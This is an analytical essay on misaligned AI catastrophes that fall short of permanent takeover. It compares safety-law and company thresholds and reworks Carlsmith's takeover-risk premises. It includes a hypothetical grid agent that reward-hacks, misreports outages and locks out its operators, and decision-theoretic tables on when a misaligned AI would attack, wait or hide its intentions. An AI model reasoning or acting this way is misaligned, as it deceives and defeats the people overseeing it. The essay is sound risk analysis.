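# Misaligned AI catastrophes short of permanent human disempowerment

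## What counts as a misaligned AI catastrophe without takeover

A misaligned AI catastrophe short of takeover is an event in which an AI system, acting on goals or tendencies that its developers and users did not intend, causes mass death or society-wide damage, but humans remain in control afterward. The system might start a war, bring down infrastructure or release a pathogen. The best-known arguments about misaligned AI concern a worse outcome, in which AI systems take control permanently. Catastrophes short of takeover also come up in safety laws, AI companies' risk policies and forecasting surveys, which define "catastrophe" in very different ways.

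In a hypothetical case, a regional electricity company gives control of switches in part of its network to an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. The company scores the agent on how rarely lines and transformers exceed their rated load. When demand rises during a heatwave, the agent disconnects several districts, which is a normal emergency measure, and the overloads stop. It then leaves those districts without power and disconnects more as the heat continues, because a disconnected line cannot exceed its rated load. Its status messages describe each outage as protective, and the staff believe them for some days. Restarting the network by hand takes most of another week. By then, 400 people have died and the region has lost $30 billion.

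This is misalignment, because the definition depends on intention and nobody at the company intended a tendency to keep a city dark. The company wanted a working power supply and gave the agent a number that stood in for one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Whoever chose the number may be to blame, since the agent arguably did exactly as instructed, but the behaviour was still unintended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) draws a similar line, using "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives.

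A blackout with the same death toll could fall into a different category if its cause were different. If a broken sensor reports cool lines as overheating, and the agent disconnects them as its designers would have wanted had the reading been right, the blackout is an accident, not a result of misalignment. If an extortionist breaks in and orders the agent to cut the power, the blackout is misuse, which means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Some cases are mixed, such as when an extortionist orders a ten-minute outage and the agent prolongs it for its own reasons.

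Suppose the agent also revokes the operators' passwords, because its score drops when they reconnect districts. That is power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep resources, access or influence that nobody meant the system to have. It is still far from takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, because engineers can drive to the substations and throw the switches themselves. Laws and company policies often use a looser term, "loss of control", for cases between the two. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies it to risks that arise when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which would cover operators being locked out for a week as well as something permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

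### Three levels of outcome

The lowest level is the serious incident. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced AI models enacted in September 2025, defines a similar category, the "critical safety incident". Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, a single injury qualifies if it results from loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring also qualifies, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test built to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The legal category also includes harm from a full catastrophe, so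 this report uses "serious incident" only for events too small to be catastrophes.

The next level of severity is a catastrophe that kills people but leaves humans in control. People switch the system off, rebuild, and perhaps change the rules. Some writers hope such a disaster would act as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger.

The most severe category is existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes to be the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers and rejects a definition that equates existential catastrophe with extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* likewise counts irrecoverable collapse as an existential risk even if some people survive.

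Collapse without recovery therefore belongs at the top level, even without a takeover. For example, the blackout could spread across continents and last until factories, water systems and farms can no longer restart, and the survivors might never rebuild. No AI system would rule them, and the agent itself would have stopped when the electricity did. Permanent disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to shape their future, and these survivors would literally meet that definition, although nothing took power from them. At the middle level, humanity eventually recovers. This distinction is awkward to apply because survivors five years after the collapse couldn't be sure whether recovery would come.

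Disempowerment also need not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith treats the claim that disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, the last of six. How much is lost and who ends up in control are separate measures, since an event can do great damage while leaving humans in control, or the reverse.

### The thresholds in use

"Mass death or society-wide damage" has no number in it. People who need a number have chosen very different ones.

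Carlsmith's threshold appears in the fourth premise, that some deployed AI systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. The report takes "high-impact" to mean more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. This figure is illustrative, and the report gives no equivalent number of deaths. The damage is added up across all the systems involved, so two thousand separate failures costing half a billion dollars each would reach the threshold. Damage from a system that never sought power would not count.

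California's threshold is much lower. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Legislators lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 during drafting, according to California State Assembly analyses of two versions of the bill, but left the $1 billion figure unchanged.

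Size alone does not satisfy the definition. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These clauses matter more than the numbers for the grid case. The agent had authority over the switches, so its conduct was hardly a cyberattack. If a human engineer had done the same, a prosecutor would probably consider manslaughter or negligence, and neither is on the list. So the blackout with 400 dead may fall outside the definition, while the version with revoked passwords falls inside it with the same death toll. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations,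 so an agent built on a smaller model is exempt whatever it does. Short descriptions of the law omit much of this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains the term by deaths and dollars, and gives as an example large-scale attacks on power grids, which fit the definition more easily than this blackout does.

OpenAI sets a still higher bar. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high on purpose and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. It most closely tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, currently in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The grid agent might score low in all three areas, since it had been given control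 of the switches and needed no unusual skill.

OpenAI also uses the Californian figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, has a threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion, and warns that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's older framework. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May 2026, it described the older one as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of the older framework in August, after one unreleased model broke into an outside company's systems during testing and another came close to the framework's top level for cyber capability. The rewrite could change the older framework's figure for severe harm.

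Forecasters have mostly considered catastrophes much larger than all of these. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a forecasting project that asked about extinction and, separately, about "catastrophic risk", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a recurring survey of AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and the public, uses almost the same threshold. In today's population of a little over 8 billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity and would not have met the threshold. The same survey also includes a far smaller event, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

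Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used an intermediate threshold. According to a summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

| Threshold | People | Money | Other conditions | Invented blackout (400 dead, $30 billion) |
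|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, text in AGORA | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | Single incident; weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evading control | Large enough, but may fail the conduct clauses |
| LEAP, smaller event | At least 50 dead | $100 billion | AI-driven | Counts |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | None on conduct | Too small |
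| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million dead | Over $100 billion | Or intangible damage to civilisation | Too small |
| Carlsmith, fourth premise | None given | Over $1 trillion | Unintended power-seeking; damage added up across systems | Too small, and no power-seeking |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity | None given | Within five years | Too small |

The highest death threshold is about 16 million times the lowest, while the highest dollar threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Because the definitions join the two thresholds with "or", an event needs to meet only the easier one, and which one is easier varies. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives a rough comparison: $2 billion per death in LEAP's smaller event, $20 million per casualty in SB 53, and $100,000 per death in the study by Saeri and colleagues. In practice, the test for LEAP's smaller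 event is whether 50 people die. The test in Saeri and colleagues is mostly about financial loss, and a market crash that killed nobody could meet it.

The probability of an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. For 2050, LEAP's median expert put the chance of the smaller event having occurred at 62%, and the chance of the larger one at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both questions cover AI-caused harm of every kind, including misuse, so these figures are not probabilities of a *misaligned* catastrophe.

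None of these thresholds is uniquely correct, but some fit the subject better than others. A threshold of fifty deaths would include many airliner crashes, though few people would call a single crash damage to a whole society. A threshold of ten per cent of humanity would exclude nearly every disaster in recorded history. OpenAI's "thousands" or "hundreds of billions" is probably closest to the ordinary meaning of the words. By that standard, the hypothetical blackout is a very bad incident but would have to be about ten times worse to qualify.

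### Two questions

Once a level of harm is fixed, call it X, the chance that misaligned AI causes at least that much harm has two parts:

P(harm ≥ X) = P(harm ≥ X, with takeover) + P(harm ≥ X, without takeover)

Arguments about takeover bear on the first part, which leaves the question of how much the second part adds. Carlsmith argues for concentrating on systems that seek power because the harm other systems can do is more easily limited by the power they already have, and they will not resist when people step in. He therefore finds it hard to see why humans would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale. This argument has some force for existential catastrophe, but it settles much less at lower values of X, where the power a system already has may be enough to cause the harm. The amount the second part adds could also differ a great deal between a thousand deaths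 and 800 million.

Lowering the bar for catastrophe raises the probability that misalignment causes one, but that does not by itself move misalignment up the ranking against misuse. More misaligned systems could meet a lower bar, but so could more terrorists and criminals, few of whom could take over the world and some of whom could kill thousands. Comparing the two risks makes sense only with the same threshold of harm for both, which existing rules at least allow. SB 53's findings mention malicious uses and malfunctions together as sources of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one definition of severe harm, with separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model. Neither document ranks the two risks by likelihood.

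## Which steps of the takeover argument a catastrophe does not need

Carlsmith divides the path to an AI takeover into six premises and gives each one a probability, so anyone interested in lesser catastrophes can remove the premises that only a takeover needs and work out what remains. The premises describe the world by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. They concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.

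| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
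| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the final product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

By the end of premise 4, the trillion dollars of damage has already happened. Premise 5 splits the worlds with that much damage into 40% where AI systems go on to take over and 60% where they do not:

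P(at least a catastrophe) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 13.5%

P(takeover) = 13.5% × 0.40 ≈ 5.4%

P(catastrophe short of takeover) = 13.5% × (1 − 0.40) ≈ 8.1%

The 8.1% follows from Carlsmith's credences, though he does not state it. Unlike the 13.5%, it excludes worlds that end in takeover. On these numbers, a catastrophe short of takeover is 1.5 times as likely as a takeover, and a catastrophe with or without takeover is 2.5 times as likely.

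The 8.1% covers everything except permanent disempowerment by 2070, so it includes takeovers still under way at that date. It also includes stalemates in which humans have to share power with AI systems they cannot dislodge, an outcome Carlsmith considers dire. It is not a probability of mass death, because damage in premise 4 is measured in dollars. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. AI systems could steal a trillion dollars without killing anyone. They could also kill fifty thousand people while doing less financial damage than Katrina.

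The later revision makes the figure even less certain, because Carlsmith's note gives no new credences for the separate premises. Suppose the total is now exactly 10%. If all of the increase came from premise 5, his credence in that premise would be about 78%, and the chance of a catastrophe short of takeover would fall to about 3%. If it all came from the first four premises, that chance would rise to about 16%. Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate for the whole argument moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

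The first two premises were forecasts made in 2021. A reader who now considers both settled can set them to 100%, which gives a 26% chance of a catastrophe, made up of 10.4% for takeover and 15.6% for a catastrophe without takeover. Even these figures may be too low, because Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 partly reflects the decades he thought researchers might have to solve the problem.

### What mass harm needs

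A catastrophe short of takeover still has four requirements. A system must be capable enough to do the damage, behave in a way nobody intended, and have access to something dangerous, and people must fail to stop it in time.

How much capability a misaligned AI needs to cause a catastrophe depends on what it already controls. An AI that controls a region's power switches could black out the region with very little skill, while one with only an internet connection would have to be an excellent hacker. Some catastrophes therefore require much less than an APS system. Carlsmith also notes that an APS system with only narrow expertise could be very dangerous. For example, one skilled in science could design a new virus, and one that controls automated weapons could use them.

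A misalignment catastrophe still requires unintended behaviour, which is part of the definition of misalignment, but that behaviour can be rarer than in Carlsmith's argument. His premise 3 is that safe APS systems are generally difficult to build. A single disaster needs only one misaligned system, which somebody could build even if alignment were usually easy. Carlsmith names a similar case, where "alignment is easy but we mess up anyway", as a possible omission in his replies to a critic, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, which are included in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

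A catastrophe can also result from less severe misalignment than a takeover requires. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that ordinary misalignment gives little reason to fear a takeover. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but harmless. For a takeover, systems must want power so much, or care so little about people, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad compares this with robbing a bank. Money is useful for almost any purpose, but most people who want it would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

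A system can cause mass harm without trying to rule the world, but it needs a much worse fault than a harmless preference such as a liking for green tea. It has to give too little weight to thousands of lives, or fail to consider them at all. Part of Thorstad's objection still applies here. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. A model that reliably refused this would presumably also refuse to poison a city. But the question described an atrocity in plain words, and an agent managing a power grid from line temperatures and load figures may get no such description. Carlsmith also distinguishes understanding what people want from pursuing it, and a good answer to a moral question is mainly evidence of understanding.

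Carlsmith's argument has no separate premise about access, since an AI system can gain access by seeking power. People can also grant it, and Carlsmith expects strong pressure to do so once systems become useful enough. In a severe pandemic, for example, few governments would want to turn down a system that could rapidly design a vaccine, even if they knew it might misbehave in some circumstances. He also expects factories, laboratories, weapons and electrical grids to become more automated, which would make them easier for an AI system to control. Formal deployment isn't strictly necessary either, because a capable system might escape a test environment and then cause damage.

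Mass harm and takeover differ most in how long humans have to stop the system. A takeover succeeds only if humans never manage to correct the system. Mass harm can happen if they correct it a few days late, as in the hypothetical blackout, or a few minutes late if it controls weapons.

### Five features that takeover stories usually include

Power-seeking is the most prominent of these features, and Carlsmith himself describes a harmful failure without it. In his example, an AI system is supposed to send electricity to two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. He calls this behavior misaligned and possibly quite harmful, but not a threat to humanity's whole future, because the system does not try to gain computing power or resist removal. For mass harm, power-seeking matters most when a system starts with little access, because a system needs to take less if people have already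 given it more authority.

This changes which evidence is relevant. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, a near-synonym for reward hacking, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking by AI. The review predates incidents such as the OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems during testing. One of its examples of specification gaming is a healthcare screening system deployed in 2019, whose developers trained it to predict the cost of patients' care. Because unequal access to healthcare meant less spending on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It did harm through the authority hospitals had given it, without trying to gain more.

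An argument about mass harm can therefore rely on the better-supported half of Hadshar's evidence. A biased screening system is still far from a catastrophe. To cause one, Hadshar notes, a faulty goal must be subtle enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting, yet lead to extremely bad behaviour once deployed. As of 2023, no known case of specification gaming had been catastrophic.

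A catastrophe also does not require an AI with long-term goals. Such goals matter for takeover because a system with a distant objective has time to accumulate power and a reason to make short-term sacrifices, such as behaving well until people trust it. Carlsmith considers building systems with only short-term goals as a possible safeguard, but warns that a very capable system could still do a lot of harm in a short time. For example, an agent whose only goal is to keep this afternoon's overload count low has no reason to plan a coup, but it could still cut off a hospital to meet that goal.

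Only some catastrophes require concealment. A dangerous system has to pass testing, and it can do so by deliberately behaving well while people are watching. But Carlsmith also describes systems that behave well in testing without any deception and fail later under conditions the tests did not include. His electricity system, for example, would pass any test that did not include the right kind of storm. After deployment, the need for concealment depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If harm builds up over weeks, misleading status reports could allow an incident to become a catastrophe, whereas a missile launch does not need to be concealed afterwards.

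Copies of a system do not need to coordinate to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith says that many uncoordinated systems could together cause one even if no single system did. If a thousand companies run the same model, their copies may share the same fault, and one unusual event could trigger it everywhere at once without the copies communicating.

The last of the five steps, surviving a human response, is necessary for an AI takeover but not for many kinds of mass harm. If an AI system released a pathogen, the pathogen would keep spreading even if engineers shut the system down an hour later.

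### Why the argument continues to disempowerment

Carlsmith's argument continues past a trillion dollars of damage because he thinks power-seeking systems would resist correction. He contrasts them with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not adapt to thwart the cleanup. A power-seeking AI system could work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with better planning than theirs, and if it kept winning, it could gain permanent control.

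Passive damage can still kill very many people, even if the system later accepts shutdown, because the harm can occur before anyone tries to shut it down.

Carlsmith's discussion of what happens after a failure shows the same difference. He uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. Some corrections would be easy, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Removing a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder. He also expects serious incidents to prompt wider changes, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even global bans. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to countries such as the United States cutting back on nuclear power.

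In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with a biological weapon, killing 50 million people. Humans regain control by turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He thinks this could lead to research bans, intense international coordination and threats to bomb countries that build very large computing clusters. These measures might well prevent a later takeover, but they would come too late to prevent the catastrophe itself.

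Correction therefore affects these probabilities in two ways. If early, smaller failures lead people to fix or withdraw dangerous systems, the trillion dollars of damage may never happen, and the 13.5% falls. Carlsmith gives this as one of his reasons for doubting premise 4. If correction works only after the damage, it makes takeover less likely and catastrophe short of takeover more likely by the same amount. For example, raising the chance that late correction succeeds from 60% to 80% would halve the probability of takeover to 2.7% and raise the probability of catastrophe short of takeover to 10.8%, while their sum stayed at 13.5%. Late correction could also prevent a second disaster, but the 13.5% does not include that benefit because it is only the probability that damage crosses the threshold once.

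Soares doubts that people would learn much from such a warning. He describes Covid-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicts that governments will not even ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. AI companies have far more money behind them than that research does. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling, but points out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and provoked strong reactions. If Soares is right, correction would probably fail in both places, so more catastrophes would happen and a larger share of them would end in takeover.

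### Does multiplying premises understate the risk?

Soares also has a more general objection to Carlsmith's method, and it applies to the 8.1% too. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to avoid very high probabilities, and multiplying several moderate ones gives a small number almost regardless of the subject. At 50% per premise, six premises give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects this format. Critics call this the multiple-stage or multi-stage fallacy.

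Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so his credence in premise 5 should assume that the first four premises are true. In that world, people would have built powerful systems that they could not make safe, deployed them anyway and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Whatever caused those failures, perhaps incompetent institutions or unexpectedly rapid progress, would probably make the next failure more likely. Soares thinks people underestimate how much this correlation should raise the later probabilities.

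Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats survival as the default. One could instead list the things humanity needs to survive, such as twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Soares gives these illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Multiplying conditions for survival exaggerates the danger in the same way that multiplying the steps to catastrophe understates it.

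Carlsmith was aware of the problem, and his original report includes a three-premise version that also comes to about 5%. In his reply to Soares, he says that some claims really do have many parts. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery, should be tiny. He says an argument should be divided where its real uncertainties are, and he thinks three stages are close to the minimum here: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to deal with it. He sees no strong reason for the date AI arrives to be closely tied to how hard it is to align. He also points out that humanity might survive without all three items on Soares's list.

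Both have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The correlation argument is strongest for premises 4 and 5, because premise 5 describes the systems in premise 4 doing the same kind of thing on a larger scale. Carlsmith partly concedes this, saying he had been considering a higher credence for premise 5 because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may be more closely linked than he had allowed.

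Dropping takeover from the argument means removing premise 5, which divides the takeover probability by the credence in that premise. Carlsmith's credence is 40%, so his figure becomes two and a half times as large. Soares gives the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, so removing premise 5 raises his figure only from 69% to 73%.

| Credences used | At least a catastrophe | Takeover | Catastrophe short of takeover |
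|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's | 13.5% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Soares's | 73% | 69% | 4% |
| Soares's for premises 1–4, Carlsmith's for premise 5 | 73% | 29% | 44% |

So a much more pessimistic view of AI can imply a *lower* chance of a catastrophe short of takeover, because on that view nearly every catastrophe ends in takeover. Neither writer endorses the combination in the last row, but it shows how much the result depends on premise 5. The 8.1% is a serious underestimate if Carlsmith's numbers are too low only in the earlier premises, but an overestimate if the main mistake is in premise 5.

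The multiple-stage objection cannot settle which of these is right. Soares has a separate reason for his 95%. He thinks very few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expects small improvements in the quality of an AI system's thinking to bring sudden jumps in what it can do, so developers might pass through the intermediate range in a weekend. He thinks the scenario with 50 million deaths might change people's minds, but he does not expect it to happen because it also requires such a narrow level of capability.

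Carlsmith, by contrast, expects systems to improve and spread more gradually, with people learning from failures. If he is right, society could spend years with systems that can cause a disaster but cannot win a war against humanity. Soares's argument is also weaker for systems that already control something dangerous. An agent running a power grid can do great damage without new scientific powers, and it may be nowhere near able to kill everyone.

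### Routes that premise 4 leaves out

Even the 13.5% estimate includes conditions that mass harm does not require. Premise 4 requires unintended power-seeking by a deployed APS system. This excludes Carlsmith's own example of the two towns, however many people die in the storm. It also excludes systems too simple to count as APS and systems that escape from testing before deployment. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises miss some routes to existential catastrophe, and he would add a percentage point or two to his total for power-seeking scenarios that do not quite fit. Neither the total nor this addition covers misalignment without power-seeking.

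If one accepts his credences, then, 13.5% is a minimum for misaligned AI causing a trillion dollars of damage:

P(at least a catastrophe) = 13.5% + P(catastrophe only by routes outside premises 1–4)

Carlsmith gives no figure for the second term, but almost any catastrophe caused by failures without power-seeking would fall short of takeover, since it is hard to see how AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity without seeking or defending power.

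There are two reasons to expect the addition to be modest at this threshold. First, a system that fails without resisting correction resembles other dangerous technology, which companies have strong incentives to make safe. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company around $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Second, passive accidents rarely cause a trillion dollars of damage, and by Carlsmith's figure even Chernobyl did not. The missing routes would matter considerably more if the threshold were a few thousand deaths, because a single badly designed system controlling a grid or a chemical plant might cause that many.

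## Why a misaligned system might cause mass harm without gaining control

A misaligned system could kill thousands of people without gaining control in at least four ways. It could try to take over and fail. It could use threats or attacks to get something smaller, such as a delay to its own shutdown. It could cause the deaths as a side effect of an ordinary task, or it could behave so erratically that no goal explains its actions. The best-known reason to expect few such disasters is that a system capable of causing one would usually be able to take control, or be patient enough to wait until it could. This is a serious reason to doubt that failed takeover attempts would be common, but it applies much less to side effects and erratic behaviour.

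### Failed bids for control

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) tells a story about an AI system that is supposed to make perfume but secretly makes and releases a supervirus. The virus does not work as planned, but the outbreak kills several thousand people.

Whether a system would take a gamble like this depends on its alternatives. In the simplest version of the rule, it attacks when

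q × G > W

where q is its chance of success, G is the value it places on having control, and W is the value it expects from waiting, including any better chance to attack later. This version treats failure as worth nothing. If failure has some value F to the system, which could be negative, the condition becomes q × G + (1 − q) × F > W.

In a later essay, Carlsmith breaks these values down further. A system may dislike what it would have to do to win, such as lying or killing, which lowers G. It may dislike the consequences of failing, which lowers F. It may be fairly satisfied with behaving as people want, which raises W. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it, but would have to live on the run if she succeeded.

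Suppose an employee has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing from her company, with invented values of 4 for success, −3 for failure and 1 for keeping her job. Stealing is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so she stays honest. If she learns that the company will fire her next week, staying honest is worth about 0, and stealing becomes the better option even though her odds haven't improved. But if she expects a promotion that would raise her odds to 90%, a later theft is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3, so she should behave perfectly until then.

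Carlsmith points out that much of this stops mattering when a system can take over very easily. If it is almost certain to succeed, it can ignore what would happen if it failed, and it can probably find a way to take over without doing anything it dislikes. Failed takeover attempts come from systems that can't take over so easily, so their other motives matter much more.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, compares how much an AI system gains by cooperating with humans and by confronting them. The system earns a reward r at each time step, and at each step humans shut it down permanently with probability p. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to a reward one step later. Cooperating forever is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). Confronting humans loses the system an amount of reward C immediately but removes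 the risk of shutdown, so it is worth −C + γr / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, confrontation is worth more than cooperation if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which rules out failed bids. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, that failure means immediate shutdown, and that C is zero. Confrontation then pays when

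q > (1 − γ) / [γ(1 − γ(1 − p))]

The table gives the chance of success a system would need.

| Weight on reward one step later (γ) | 1% shutdown risk per step | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (patient) | 51% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.9 | Never worth it | 58% | 20% |
| 0.5 (short-sighted) | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never worth it |

A patient system that is fairly safe from shutdown would attack only if its odds of winning were at least 51%, but one that expects to be shut down or replaced within a few steps would attack at 2%. A poor status quo also lowers the threshold. If a system's rewards under human control are only a tenth of what it would get after winning, every threshold is divided by ten. The patient system's threshold falls to about 5%, and even the short-sighted system would attack if its odds were better than about 20%.

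A short-sighted system has less reason to attack, because most of the benefits of control come later, but it also has less reason to wait. The table makes short-sightedness look reassuring partly because Saklakov assumes that a system's prospects do not improve while it waits, which leaves out the main reason for patience. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of taking over now and would have a 30% chance in two years. If it cares only about control, it should wait unless it thinks its chance of lasting that long is below about 3%. If it cares about nothing beyond next month, the better odds give it no reason to wait.

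Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the system could use whatever it seized. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power would help, but the system may not have time to hack into other machines and use them. A short time horizon therefore makes an attempt at world conquest unlikely, but it does much less to prevent a quick, destructive grab for something close at hand.

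A huge prize doesn't give a misaligned system a reason to attack now rather than wait if it could win the same prize later. The system should attack now only if its chances would be worse later. titotal imagines a flawed system that attacks with a one-in-a-million chance of success because winning would give it a galaxy. titotal argues that its later chances might be even worse, since humans could discover the plot or a stronger AI with other goals could arrive first, and the weakest systems have the most reason to expect replacement.

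Even a system that expects to be replaced may have better options than an attack. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional misaligned model, CoCo-Q, that wants to seize power but knows it is too weak. It finds security flaws in its datacentre, decides that none is worth the risk of exposure, and limits itself to quietly sabotaging safety research. A more capable successor later takes over. CoCo-Q benefits only if that successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it, and a system that wants power for itself can't count on either. Redwood Research therefore proposes that people offer such models payment for revealing their misalignment and helping with safety. A credible offer raises W in the rule.

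### The narrow-band argument

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that failed takeover attempts by AI are unlikely. He thought the range of capability in which a system could do frightening damage but still fail to take over was very narrow, and that a system within that range would probably realise this and bide its time. He found it implausible, for example, that an AI about as clever as a very clever politician would try to conquer the world but take only North Korea before people stopped it.

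He still gave about a 5% chance to something like a failed attempt at escape and conquest. In his version, which is the low-W case of the decision rule, a system in the narrow band knows it has perhaps a 1% chance of success but has little to gain by waiting.

Kokotajlo was originally asking about an event that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who doubted that AI was an existential risk. A disaster could kill far more people than most wars do without meeting that test. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the bar was too high. He asked whether Kokotajlo thought the narrow band existed for humans, since very few people could take over a country but many could kill plenty of other people. Kokotajlo replied that almost no humans come close to being able to take over the world, but agreed that plenty are willing and able to do evil things. If evil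 acts were enough to count, he said, the narrow band would not hold for humans or for AI.

This concession matters for catastrophes short of takeover. The lower edge of the band depends on what counts as frightening damage, and a few thousand deaths is a much easier standard to meet than persuading half of all sceptics. The range between being able to kill a few thousand people and being able to defeat humanity looks wide, at least if AI systems improve gradually. If Soares is right about sudden jumps, systems might pass through that range quickly.

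Christiano also expected misaligned systems to have varied motives. He predicted that AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. He expected such failures to be infrequent but occasionally large. He put the chance that all misaligned systems would want to take over at perhaps 10–20%, in which case the only frightening event people could see would be a failed takeover. He thought it more likely that people would gradually eliminate the other failures until only patient, treacherous ones remained. On that view, disasters could be fairly common at first, then become rarer but more dangerous.

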